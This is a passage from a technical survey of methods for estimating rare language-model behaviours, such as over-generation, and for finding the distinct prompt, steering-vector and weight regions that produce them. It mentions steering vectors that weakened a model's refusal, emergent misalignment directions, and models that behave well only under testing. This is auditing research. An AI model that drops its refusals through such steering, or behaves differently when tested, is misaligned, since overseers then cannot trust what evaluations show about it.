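In an invented example where a and b are single numbers, three inputs have a = 1, 2 and 5 and b = 3, 4 and 1, and the behaviour requires a + b > 8. None of the three inputs meets this condition, but one of the nine ways to pair an a with a b does (5 + 4), so QLD estimates a probability of 1/9. The estimate is sound if a and b are independent. If a large a never occurs with a large b in the real model, the true probability may be zero.

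The last estimator, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), fits a bell curve to the gap between the chosen token's logit and the highest logit, then uses the curve's tail to estimate the probability that the chosen token has the highest logit.

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate P̂ of a true probability P with the Itakura–Saito loss,

P/P̂ − ln(P/P̂) − 1.

The importance samplers did best, followed by QLD and then GLD, which barely beat a constant guess. ITGIS did better on smaller models and MHIS on larger ones. Wu and Hilton did the work at the Alignment Research Center, whose summary, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, suggests that larger models depend more on combinations of tokens.

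ARC is nevertheless more interested in estimators like QLD, because finding an input is sometimes infeasible. Its example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a code designed to be impossible to reverse. Nobody can find an input that gives a particular hash, but treating the hashes as random gives a good estimate of that hash's probability. Such estimators can estimate a behaviour's total probability without finding any of the input regions that produce it.

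In any case, QLD couldn't separate regions of prompts, because all prompts that trigger a given token, even those from separate groups, have activations in a single region just before the output step. That step multiplies the activation vector by a fixed matrix, so requiring the token's logit to exceed every other token's gives a set of linear inequalities. The vectors that satisfy all of them form a convex set, which contains the line segment between any two of its points.

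### Splitting in activation space

ARC mentions that Webb and colleagues had used adaptive multilevel splitting on image classifiers, and that it could be adapted to this benchmark. Parulekar and Liu did so in July 2026, but over activations instead of inputs. They call their method Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS). For each reference distribution, it works like this:

1. Run the model on 65,536 inputs and record the 512 activations just before the final normalisation and output step.
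2. Rescale the activations so that the new coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal spread.
3. Adopt a prior in which every coordinate independently follows a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom. This is a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails. At a value of 6, its density is over 100,000 times that of a standard Gaussian.
4. Start with 2,000 points. At each level, discard the lowest-scoring 60% and copy the survivors. The score is again the logit difference, with a threshold of zero.
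5. Move every point with 900 Langevin steps, rejecting any step that falls below the level.

The gradient in these Langevin steps comes only from the prior, so it pulls points back towards ordinary activations, while the rising level pushes them towards the chosen token.

When 40% of samples survive each level, estimating a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 levels and over 40 million evaluations of the score, although each evaluation runs only the last part of the model. GA-AMLS took 300 to 400 times as long as QLD and three to seven times as long as the importance samplers, so the methods were not compared at equal running time.

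### Why the ranking depends on the loss

The Itakura–Saito loss is infinite for an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton got round this by fitting a curve to each method's estimates before scoring them, but the fit uses the true probabilities, which nobody would have in a real application. Parulekar and Liu score the raw estimates with a new loss,

∫ (t − P) · (t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = P to t = P̂,

rescaled so that equally large relative errors count about the same for rare and less rare tokens. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite at zero. The exponent α sets the balance between overestimates and underestimates: they count equally at α = 1.5, and α = 2 with ε = 0 gives the Itakura–Saito loss. These are the average losses over the eight distributions, where lower is better:

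| Layers | α | MHIS | ITGIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 456 | 225 | 67 | 17 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 453 | 443 | 54 | 51 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 380 | 707 | 47 | 28 |
| 1 | 2 | 312,000 | 83,800 | 8 | 670 |
| 2 | 2 | 285,000 | 338,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 | 2 | 279,000 | 538,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

The importance samplers rank last in Parulekar and Liu's comparison, although they ranked first in Wu and Hilton's study. The samplers often estimate a probability of zero, and the new comparison counts these estimates in full instead of correcting them with a fitted curve. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the public code for QLD, which improved its results.

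GA-AMLS beats or roughly ties with QLD at α = 1.5 and loses clearly at α = 2. The penalties for single errors, with ε = 0, explain why:

| Estimate | α = 1.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 times too high | 59 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 times too low | 59 | 992 |

QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. GA-AMLS's estimates are centred closer to the true values but vary more, and at α = 2 a few severe underestimates dominate its average. Parulekar and Liu conclude that the choice between the two methods should depend on the use. Someone auditing for catastrophic failures may prefer QLD's false alarms to GA-AMLS's occasional severe underestimates.

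GA-AMLS's advantage at α = 1.5 is also less certain than it looks from the averages. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ gets only about four hits in the 4.3 billion reference runs, so the estimate treated as its true probability has a typical error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu left out the tokens with the fewest hits, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD consistently. It still beat QLD at all three model sizes on tokens with 50 to 200 hits, which have probabilities of roughly one to five in 100 million.

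Repeating a run doesn't reveal these errors, because GA-AMLS gives nearly the same wrong answer each time. Over five runs on each of 264 targets, differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance in the error.

The prior is the most likely cause of the worst misses. Parulekar and Liu tested 12 hard tokens on inputs made of hexadecimal characters. With a Gaussian prior, the estimates for 92% of the tokens were at least 1,000 times too low, compared with 50% for a Student-t prior with ten degrees of freedom, 8% with five and none with three. Heavier-tailed priors clearly gave fewer of these underestimates, but 12 tokens are too few to choose between five and three degrees of freedom, since 8% is a single token.

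They argue that poor mixing was not the cause, because the chains accepted the intended share of steps and their scores became nearly independent within tens of steps. But a chain stuck in one mode can pass both checks, and the heavy-tailed prior can create separate modes within a single connected region. For example, the behaviour might require two coordinates to add up to more than 20. The prior's density is about 160 times higher near (20, 0) and (0, 20) than at (10, 10), so a chain could stay near one of those ends while its score varied freely.

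### Activations that no prompt produces

A sampler that moves through activation space may reach vectors that no text can produce. There are finitely many 20-token inputs, so their activations are isolated points in a continuous space, and the sampler will almost never land exactly on one. It is more useful to check whether real activations lie near the sampler's points and occur there as often as the prior implies.

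To address this problem, Parulekar and Liu base the prior on activations from real inputs, which makes the sampler more likely to stay near those activations. They accept that this is only a partial solution, call the remaining gap a fundamental limitation of activation-space methods, and recommend checking results against actual inputs.

The benchmark supports their answer on total probability, since many of the estimates are close to values obtained by running real inputs. But the prior treats the coordinates as independent, so it may give too much probability to combinations that never occur and too little to others that do, and these errors can cancel in the total. To find examples, a searcher would have to look for prompts whose activations come close to each of the final activation vectors. If no prompt came close to any vector in a cluster, that cluster would be an artefact of the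 prior.

### Splitting over real prompts

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (September 2026) avoid this problem in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* with a method called RARETRAP. It moves through a continuous space where every point corresponds to a real prompt, and it needs only the tested model's responses.

RARETRAP starts from a vector z of 200 independent Gaussian numbers. A second model, the surrogate, supplies a table of token embeddings with mean μ and covariance matrix C. For each of 40 positions, RARETRAP computes

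e_ℓ = μ + C^(1/2) · Q · R_ℓ · z

and picks the token whose embedding is nearest to e_ℓ. Q is a random matrix that carries the 200 numbers into the larger embedding space, and R_ℓ is a random rotation for position ℓ. Both stay fixed throughout a run, so z determines the whole prompt. A small change in z may leave every token as it was or replace a few of them. The reference distribution is the distribution of prompts that this procedure generates, and nearly all of them are unreadable strings in a mixture of scripts.

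The study looks at two ways in which a model can waste computing power. Over-generation means producing at least 20,000 tokens. The measure of degenerate repetition is

1 − D₂ · D₃ · D₄,

where D_n is the share of distinct sequences among all the n-token sequences in the response. The threshold is 0.99, so a response counts if, for example, only a fifth of its two-, three- and four-token sequences are distinct (1 − 0.2³ = 0.992).

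RARETRAP first tries 200 random prompts. If at least 20 show the behaviour, it reports their share and stops. Otherwise it extends the sample to 1,000 and begins splitting, keeping a tenth of the prompts. Each of the 100 survivors starts a chain that adds nine more states. For Qwen3-14B with its own embeddings, a tenth of the random prompts led to responses of at least 440 tokens. In the next population, a tenth reached 645 tokens, and in the one after that, 33.1% reached 20,000. The estimate is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.331 = 0.33%, from 2,800 evaluations.

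Eshra and colleagues tested ten open-weight models on both behaviours, each with two surrogates, and reached the threshold in all 40 cases. The 16 cases that needed only 200 evaluations, the minimum they advertise, were plain random sampling. Splitting could not have helped much in some of the other cases either. In the Qwen3-14B example, 2,800 random prompts would have contained about nine hits, enough for an estimate with an error of about a third.

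They also tested over-generation on two models they class as frontier. GPT-5.4 passed 20,000 tokens on 1.3% of prompts, almost always by using its whole allowance on hidden reasoning and returning no visible text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 20,000 tokens on 0.034% of prompts at high reasoning effort, and 6,000 tokens on 0.023% at medium effort. Splitting clearly helped with Claude Sonnet 4.6, because 3,700 random prompts would have contained about one hit. But these models choose their words partly at random, so some prompts may have survived a level because of one unusually long answer.

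To check RARETRAP's estimates, the researchers ran it five times in each of four settings. In every setting, the average estimate fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities covered by this check, which is far from Wu and Hilton's one in a billion.

RARETRAP can underestimate a probability when many points have the same score. It multiplies by 0.1 for each completed level, even if ties let 15% of the points reach the new cutoff. In one run with only 100 latent numbers, the cutoff stayed at 275 tokens for two levels in a row. Counting both levels would have made the estimate ten times smaller without any progress, and the paper gives no probability for that run. Eshra and colleagues acknowledge the problem and leave it to future work. GA-AMLS avoids this error by multiplying by the fraction of points that reaches the cutoff.

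### Several regions, or a few families?

RARETRAP's output includes the prompts that reached the threshold. It is hard to tell whether these prompts come from several regions, because many of them may descend from copies of the same early survivor.

Suppose that every point has a one-in-ten chance of surviving each cut. The chance that a survivor and its nine successors all fail at the next cut is then 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. About 49 of the first 100 survivors would still have descendants in the last population of a four-level run, and about 33 would in a six-level run. The real numbers are probably lower, since families that start with higher scores have an advantage. A region with only one of the first 100 survivors would have an even chance of disappearing during a four-level run, through the same kind of drift that Buchner analysed in nested sampling.

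The members of a family also stay close together. Each step changes each of the 200 numbers by at most 1, and the software's target acceptance rate is about three proposals in ten. A rough calculation suggests that even with the largest steps, the last state of a chain has a correlation of about 0.7 with the first, compared with near zero for unrelated prompts.

Eshra and colleagues do not trace these families or test for separate regions, but they show a selection of responses that fail in different ways. Some models output a comment that they are stuck and then continue. Qwen3.5-9B repeated one sentence with a single word changed each time, covering more than 370 topics. OLMo-3-7B filled its response with lion emoji. These are differences in output, mostly between models, and the prompts that produced them are all similar-looking gibberish. A single region of prompts could produce several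 of these patterns, or the same pattern could come from several regions.

Each run probably finds dozens of families, but the number of regions they occupy is unknown. Sampling the latent space between two families is a direct way to test whether they share a region. For final vectors z₁ and z₂ from different families, the points cos(θ) · z₁ + sin(θ) · z₂ form an arc between them as θ goes from 0 to 90 degrees, and every point on it gives a real prompt. If the responses stay above the threshold at closely spaced points along the whole arc, the two families probably share a region. A drop below the threshold would be weaker evidence that the regions are separate, since another path might avoid it.

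At the other extreme, Phi-4-reasoning produced overlong output for all 200 random prompts with either surrogate. The behaviour must therefore cover at least about 98.5% of the reference distribution, most of which is probably one very large region.

### Whose prompts?

All these probabilities hold only for the chosen reference distribution, and RARETRAP's results show how much that choice matters. The table gives the estimated probability of over-generation with two surrogates: the tested model itself and a small model, Qwen3-0.6B.

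| Tested model | Own embeddings | Qwen3-0.6B embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.5% | 38.5% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 54.5% | 0.93% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 35% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.5% | 1.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1.9% | 9.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.39% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 0.39% |

Nemotron's figure changes by a factor of nearly 60 when Qwen3-0.6B's embeddings replace its own. Nemotron is far more prone to over-generation than Mistral when each model uses its own embeddings, but far less prone when both use Qwen3-0.6B's. Other settings also affect the estimates. For Qwen3-14B with the Qwen3-0.6B surrogate, increasing the latent vector from 100 to 400 numbers raised the estimate from 0.08% to 0.55%.

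Eshra and colleagues answer that changing the surrogate distribution changes what is measured, and that no model has a single failure rate. They present their figures as controlled comparisons rather than predictions for real users, and say that a well-aligned model should keep severe behaviour rare under every such distribution.

This is a reasonable defence of comparisons that give every model the same prompts, but the prompts in the own-embeddings column differ between models. They also tested Qwen3.8-27B and Nemotron-3.5-Lightning under two shared surrogates. Under both, Qwen3.8-27B was more prone to over-generation, by factors of 55 and 13, and Nemotron was more prone to repetition. For this pair, changing the surrogate changed the size of the gap but not the order of the models.

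The defence is weaker if the goal is to find every region. Ordinary questions have almost no probability under a distribution of mixed-script gibberish, and some texts may have no latent vector that produces them. Splitting can't reach a region that its reference distribution leaves out, however many levels it uses. Weighting the results towards ordinary text wouldn't help either, because the sample contains almost no ordinary text.

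Wu and Hilton's benchmark is similarly limited because all eight of its distributions draw each token independently. ARC calls this quite restrictive and suggests using text from a generative model instead. For a model that might behave well only during testing, ARC proposes a distribution broad enough to give some probability to any input the model could receive in deployment.

A wide distribution can also bound the behaviour's probability in real use. If one in 100 draws from the wide distribution comes from real use, then the behaviour's probability in real use is at most 100 times its probability under the wide distribution. However, the estimator has to measure probabilities 100 times smaller to give the same assurance, and the developer still has to know what real use will look like.

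## Can different internal settings produce the same behaviour?

Some behaviours may be rare under every distribution of prompts that a searcher thinks to try. The searcher can instead keep the prompt fixed and look for these behaviours by adding a steering vector to the model's activations or by changing its weights. Two very different internal changes can produce the same behaviour, so the searcher again has to decide whether to count them as separate discoveries.

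### Steering vectors without examples

Researchers usually build a steering vector by recording a layer's activations on texts that show a behaviour and on texts that don't, then subtracting one average from the other. This method works only for a behaviour they already have in mind.

A method from 2024 called MELBO, short for "mechanistically eliciting latent behaviors", finds vectors by optimisation instead. It adds a vector θ at an early layer and measures how much the activations at a later layer change. In its simplest form, with a single prompt, it maximises

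Σ_t |Z_t(θ) − Z_t(0)|², with |θ| = R,

where Z_t(θ) is the later layer's activation vector at token position t with steering, and Z_t(0) is the same vector without steering. No behaviour appears in this objective, so whatever the steered model does is a by-product of a large change in its activations.

Without the fixed length R, the search could usually raise its score just by making θ longer. The answer hardly changes if R is too small and turns to gibberish if R is too large. For most prompts the method's developer tried, some length in between gave fluent answers of a new kind. Random vectors of that length usually only reworded the normal answer.

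MELBO uses gradient ascent, so different random starts can end at different peaks. To avoid finding the same vector again, the searcher can require each new vector to be orthogonal (at right angles) to all earlier ones. This is a strict version of a similarity penalty.

The developer trained 32 orthogonal vectors on Qwen-14B-Chat using one request that the model normally refuses. Most of the vectors only reworded the refusal. Two weakened it, one moved the conversation to Minecraft, and another moved it to Dungeons & Dragons. The Minecraft vector also worked on unrelated questions. When asked how to tame a cat, the steered model recommended raw fish, which is correct in Minecraft. It also recommended fish for wolves, which is wrong in the game, although the unsteered model answered correctly when asked about wolves in Minecraft. The vector had therefore disturbed some of the model's knowledge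 as well as changing the subject.

### Hundreds of orthogonal vectors for writing code

Orthogonality was meant to produce different behaviours. A follow-up experiment, also from 2024, used it to look for many vectors with the same behaviour. It began with a MELBO vector that made a smaller model, Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, answer in Python code, and went like this:

1. Add the original vector at layer 8 and record the average activations at layer 16.
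2. Train a new vector at layer 8 to reproduce those layer-16 activations as closely as possible.
3. After each training step, remove any part of the new vector that lies along the original or an earlier find.
4. Repeat with another new vector.

The model's activations have 2,048 dimensions, so no more than 2,048 mutually orthogonal vectors can exist. The effect changed along the series:

| Position in the series | Typical answer |
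|---|---|
| 1 to about 800 | code, mostly Python |
| high 800s | code from some vectors, a mixture of refusal and code from others |
| from about 1,030 | mostly no code |
| from about 1,300 | mostly the model's normal refusal |
| after 1,558 | no effect, as the vectors' lengths approach zero |

For about the first 700 vectors, each new vector produced nearly the same next-token probabilities as the original, with a KL divergence close to zero. After that, the divergence varied widely, then settled at a high value. This measurement used one token position on one prompt, so the evidence for the figure of 800 comes mainly from reading the answers.

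The new vectors also had to be much longer than the original, which had a length of 7. Most of the successful ones had a length of about 20. When the experimenter shortened some of them to 7, they no longer produced code.

### Why so many directions work

The experimenter suggested that the model might store a common concept such as code many times, and use whichever copy interferes least with everything else it has to represent. This would explain why common behaviours might have more vectors than rarer ones, though the evidence that they did was unclear. The experimenter also doubted that a model would need 800 copies.

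The vectors might instead be artificial settings that never occur when the model reads text. They are unusually long, which supports this, but the training didn't penalise length, so shorter vectors might exist. The vectors also worked on prompts other than the one used to train them, though an artificial setting could do that too.

A third explanation is that all the vectors share a small component along one "true" code direction d, and that later layers mostly ignore the rest. Geometry limits how large this component can be. For m mutually orthogonal vectors of length 1, the squares of their cosines with any direction d add up to at most 1. If every vector has the same cosine δ with d, then

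m · δ² ≤ 1, so m ≤ 1/δ².

If every vector has a cosine of 0.3 with d, there can be at most 11 vectors. With 800 vectors, that shared cosine can be at most 0.035, so a vector of length 20 has a component of at most about 0.7 along d.

If every vector has a component of 0.7 along d, so does their average, while the other components shrink. The average should therefore produce code if the component along d is enough on its own. But the average of the first 20 vectors produced an ordinary refusal, and the average of the first three produced no code either. The average of n orthogonal vectors of length 20 has length 20/√n, which is 4.5 for 20 vectors. When the experimenter multiplied the averages by √n to restore their length, the rescaled averages produced code.

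The simplest version of the third explanation therefore fails, because the other components evidently matter too. A non-linear version could still be right. Different coding vectors at layer 8 led to activations at layer 16 that pointed in nearly the same direction, whereas random vectors did not. This shows that many directions can converge within eight layers, but it doesn't explain why, since the vectors were explicitly trained to produce matching activations at layer 16.

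### Following a path at fixed length

Orthogonal steering vectors can lie in the same connected region. On a globe, for example, the lines from the centre to the North Pole and to a point on the equator are at right angles, but both points are on one connected surface. If every mixture along a path from one steering vector to another produces the behaviour, the two vectors belong to the same connected region.

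For two orthogonal vectors v₁ and v₂ of length R, the kind of arc that could link two of RARETRAP's latent vectors also works here: cos φ · v₁ + sin φ · v₂. Every point on it has length R, because cos²φ + sin²φ = 1. The midpoint of the straight line between them has a length of only 0.71R, so if the behaviour disappears there, the steering may simply have become too weak. For two vectors of equal length at any other angle Ω below 180 degrees, the arc is

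v(φ) = [sin(Ω − φ) · v₁ + sin φ · v₂] / sin Ω,

with φ going from 0 to Ω.

The searcher should measure the behaviour on prompts not used in training. An arc from v₁ to a random vector is a useful control. If the behaviour persists along that whole arc too, the score probably isn't measuring an effect of the steering.

The points along the arc need to be close together. For vectors of length 20, a 9-degree step moves the vector by 3.1, nearly half the length of the original coding vector, while a 1-degree step moves it by 0.35. As with prompts, a drop along the arc would be only weak evidence of separate regions.

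The rescaled average of two equally long vectors is the midpoint of the arc between them. The success of the rescaled averages therefore suggests that many of the 800 coding vectors lie in one region, although the points between the midpoints and the ends remain untested. In another series, the original vector made the model set problems in science and mathematics, but the rescaled averages did so only some of the time, so that series may cover more than one region.

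Gröger and colleagues gave stronger evidence of connection because their trained shifts kept their effect along straight lines. When two equally long shifts have a cosine similarity of 0.13, the shift halfway along the line between them is 25% shorter than either, so the straight line is a harder test than an arc of constant length.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) cites the orthogonal coding vectors as a reason not to assume that vectors with low cosine similarity produce different behaviours. It also compares steering vectors by their effects in later layers. When vectors were added at different layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average changes they caused at the final layer fell into roughly three groups by direction. The change from steering at the last layer was the least similar to the others, with a cosine similarity of about 0.21, which suggests a different mechanism. A searcher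 could use this comparison to sort a long list of vectors before testing any paths.

### Does behaviour determine the vector?

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour can't single out one steering vector. Let J be the matrix that describes how each output logit responds to a small change in each activation. A short steering vector v changes the logits by about Jv. If some other vector v₀ has no effect, so that Jv₀ = 0, then

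J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv.

Adding any multiple of v₀ also leaves the logits unchanged, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect.

The algebra is correct, but it requires a v₀ with no effect. The matrix J has more rows than columns, because a vocabulary has more tokens than a layer has activations, so there may be no v₀ with exactly zero effect. J also changes from prompt to prompt, and v₀ would need to have no effect for all of them.

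Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that most directions have almost no effect in practice. They found that activations in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B varied appreciably along only 59 of 4,096 directions. But pushing activations along one of the other directions with a steering vector could still have a strong effect, and they acknowledge that they did not verify the link between variation and effect.

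Their main experiment covered five traits, such as formality and politeness, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. They added a random vector of length 1, orthogonal to v, and compared the answers with those under v alone. Trait scores differed by an average of 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below the conventional limit of 0.2 for a negligible effect. How much this proves depends on the length of v, which the description of the test doesn't give. If v has length 10, adding the random vector turns it by less than 6 degrees.

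A second test added orthogonal vectors of the same length as v and measured how far the logits moved. The table gives this change as a percentage of the change caused by v.

| Trait | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Formality | 94% | 54% |
| Sentiment | 93% | 71% |
| Truthfulness | 105% | 59% |
| Politeness | 100% | 84% |
| Agreeableness | 85% | 71% |

In Qwen, the supposedly inert additions changed the logits about as much as the steering vectors did. Venkatesh and Kurapath instead emphasise that adding an orthogonal vector to v changed the logits 27% to 53% less than replacing v with a random vector of the same length. Most of this gap is due to distance. The addition moves v by |v|, while the replacement moves it by about √2 · |v|, so if all directions had equal effects, the ratio of the first logit change to the second would be 0.71. Qwen's ratios were between 0.67 and 0.73. Only Llama's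 ratios, at 0.47 to 0.68, suggest that the orthogonal directions have less effect.

They also extracted vectors from the same examples in two ways, by taking the difference of averages and by finding the direction in which the activations vary most. The cosine similarity between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the trait scores they produced differed by at most about 0.25 standard deviations. The scores could also be this close if neither vector changed the trait much, so both vectors need to be compared with unsteered answers. Venkatesh and Kurapath say that their vectors reliably shift behaviour.

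### Examples of non-uniqueness

Training the same vector several times gives more direct evidence. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 3 12B a made-up name for a numerical function, such as dividing by four. They trained a vector, added only where the name appeared, to make the model predict the function's outputs. The steered model could often describe the function in words or code, even though they had not trained the vector for this.

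Five training runs on the same function gave vectors with low cosine similarity to each other. They were also unlike the obvious choice, the model's activations on the function's real name minus its activations on the made-up one. That difference vector worked well too in early layers. The comparison covers only the vectors' directions, so they could all still belong to one region.

*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* reports two directions at the same layer that both cause emergent misalignment but have a cosine similarity of only 0.04. The similarity may be low because both contain the relevant direction along with a lot of noise, and the paper gives some evidence for this. If each had a cosine similarity of 0.2 with a shared direction and they were otherwise unrelated, their similarity to each other would be 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

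Vectors can also look different because they come from different layers. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), a vector built from one set of test questions was not aligned with vectors built from other sets, but still worked on one of those sets. Each vector came from the layer chosen for its own set, which for this vector was layer 3 of Gemma 3 12B. Low similarity between vectors from different layers is weak evidence of different mechanisms, because the model may represent the same information differently at each layer.

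Similar directions don't guarantee similar effects either. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, consider the line from a model's current activations to activations that would express the desired concept. This line differs between inputs, and a steering vector usually has one part along it and another perpendicular to it. They argue that the perpendicular part can promote or suppress the concept, depending on which other concepts it contains, so two nearly parallel vectors may have different effects on the same input. They report evidence for this structure across 100 concepts.

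This seems to conflict with the claim that orthogonal additions hardly matter, but both could be true because opposite effects on individual prompts can cancel in an average over 100 prompts.

### Vectors from different kinds of prompt

Averages also hide a lot of variation in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used 36 sets of two-choice questions about behaviours and attitudes, and built steering vectors for Llama 2 7B in seven ways. The ways differed in whether the training prompt included the answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, or five worked examples. The behaviour score was the logit of the answer showing the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer.

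All seven kinds of vector raised the score on average, and none was clearly best. Yet vectors built from the same questions with different kinds of prompt had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. Random variation in the training sample is unlikely to explain these differences, because with 200 to 500 training examples, repeated samples using the same kind of prompt gave vectors with similarities above 0.99.

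However, steering lowered the score on about a third of the test questions, and on up to half of them in some sets. Two vectors that each work on two-thirds of the questions may both work on only one-third of them. Equal averages therefore don't establish that two vectors produce the same behaviour on the same inputs. Comparing their effects question by question would show how far they overlap.

Braun and colleagues found that steering worked best when individual pairs of examples gave similar directions. In a related thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) suggests that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. If so, the different vectors could each roughly approximate the same curved region.

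### From steering vectors to weights

A change to a model's weights can have almost the same effect as a steering vector. Wang and colleagues studied low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes a model by adding the product of two narrow matrices to a weight matrix. In one task, the model learned to prefer either risky or safe options. They recorded what the trained change added to the activations at 20 positions in a training example and 20 in an unrelated passage. Nearly all 40 vectors lay along one line, so the new weights mostly acted as a steering vector. A steering vector trained from scratch did at least as well on questions about the model's own attitude to risk.

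Searching all the weights is much harder, partly because the space of possible weights contains many exact copies of every solution. In *Split personalities in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Yallup, Handley and colleagues (2022) studied this with nested sampling on a network small enough to explore thoroughly. Its task was a noisy version of "exclusive or", where points near (1, 1) and (−1, −1) belong to one class and points near (1, −1) and (−1, 1) belong to the other. The network had two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output, with nine weights and biases. The reference distribution was uniform between −5 and 5 for each weight and bias, and the score was the likelihood of 220 training points.

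The run used 1,000 live points and found 14 prominent modes, most of which were copies. A mode counted as prominent if its share of the total probability was at least a thousandth of the largest mode's.

### Copies and real alternatives

Swapping two hidden neurons in the same layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the network's output for any input. A layer of N neurons has N! orderings, all of which give the same outputs.

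Each neuron can also change sign. The neurons here used the sigmoid function σ, for which σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). If a neuron's output has weight w, then

w · σ(z) = w − w · σ(−z).

Reversing the signs of a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight w, then adding the original w to the output bias, leaves the network's output unchanged. Each of the N neurons can be flipped independently, and the neurons can also be reordered, so there are 2^N · N! copies of each solution, or eight when N = 2.

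A barrier of poor performance can separate two networks that compute exactly the same function. Halfway along the straight line in weight space between a network and its copy with swapped neurons, both neurons have the same averaged weights and act as one. Performance collapses there because a single hidden neuron can divide the plane with only one straight line, which isn't enough for this task. Someone who counted regions in weight space would therefore count the two networks separately.

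Yallup and colleagues removed copies by restricting the first layer's weights, which form a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), one for each hidden neuron. They required a and d to be positive, ad to exceed ((b + c)/2)², and b − c to have a fixed sign. With this restriction, they found only two prominent modes, and the combined predictions looked the same as before.

These two modes were real alternatives because they made different predictions. The mode that fitted the training data best did worse on new data than the other mode, and also worse than the two combined.

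Two alternatives with eight copies each would give 16 modes, but the run found 14. Some copies may have fallen partly outside the permitted range, because changing a neuron's sign also changes the output bias. The run may also have merged or lost some modes.

The restriction can also remove real alternatives. Suppose the two hidden neurons have input weights (1, 3) and (0.1, 1). In this order, ad is 1 and ((b + c)/2)² is 2.4, so the network fails the test. In the other order, the values are 0.3 and 1, so it fails again. Reversing any signs makes a or d negative. No copy of this network passes, so the restricted search could never find it. The unchanged predictions suggest that the restriction did little harm here, but it could matter in another task.

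A safer way to remove copies is to search without the restriction and compare the results afterwards. If two networks give different outputs on any input, they are not copies. If they agree on every input tested, the searcher can look for a reordering and sign changes that turn one list of weights into the other.

Listing every copy quickly becomes impossible. With ten hidden neurons, each solution has about 3.7 billion copies, far more than any population of live points could hold. The search can safely miss most of them as long as it finds at least one copy of each distinct solution. Yallup and colleagues put the practical limit of nested sampling at around 1,000 parameters, so a search of a large language model's weights would have to be limited to a much smaller set of changes.

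LoRA provides such a set, but it also contains duplicates. For any invertible matrix C of the right size, replacing B with BC and A with C⁻¹A leaves the product BA unchanged. Two fine-tuned models can therefore have very different B and A matrices but identical weights. Comparing the products removes these duplicates without excluding any settings that produce different weights.

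## How can one tell how many regions a search has missed?

The number of times each region has turned up gives a clue to how many are still missing. If repeated searches keep returning to the same regions, there are probably few easily reached ones left, but if many regions have turned up only once, there are probably more to find. Researchers can also test a search on a model whose regions they already know, and in very small networks they can sometimes prove that none are missing.

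### Regions found only once

Suppose 50 independent searches reach 12 regions:

| Times found | Regions | Searches |
|---|---|---|
| once | 6 | 6 |
| twice | 3 | 6 |
| 10, 12 and 16 times | 3 | 38 |

The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next search finds a new region is f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of regions found exactly once and n is the number of searches. Here, 50 searches found 6 regions exactly once, so the estimate is 6/50, or 12%.

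*Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025) traces the formula to Alan Turing's work on the Enigma code. I. J. Good published it in 1953. Turing had shown him a simple justification, but Good later forgot the details.

*Forking* (2026) gives a short modern derivation. Let pᵢ be the probability that one search ends in region i. The next search finds region i for the first time if all n earlier searches missed it, so the expected chance of a new region is

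Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ.

Now imagine n + 1 searches. Region i turns up exactly once if one of them finds it and the other n miss it, which can happen in n + 1 ways. The expected number of regions found once is therefore

(n + 1) · Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ.

Dividing by n + 1 gives the expression above. The usual estimate uses n searches instead of n + 1, which makes little difference.

With only 50 searches, the estimate is rough. A guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz, set out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), limits the error to

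1/n + 2.42 · √(ln(4/γ)/n)

with probability at least 1 − γ. For 50 searches and 95% confidence, the limit is 0.74, which is useless for an estimate of 0.12. Getting it down to 0.05 takes over 10,000 searches. However, this guarantee has to hold for every possible set of probabilities. A calculation from the counts in the table suggests a typical error of about 7 percentage points.

The estimate can also put an upper limit on the chance of a behaviour that no search has found. Software testers treat each distinct test outcome as a species, by analogy with ecology. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that if testing has exposed no error, the chance that the next test reveals a new species is an upper bound on the chance that it reveals an error. If 20 outcomes occurred exactly once in 10,000 tests, that bound is about 0.2%.

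### Estimating the total

The Chao1 estimate uses the regions found twice as well. It puts the number of unseen regions at

f₁²/(2f₂) = 36/6 = 6,

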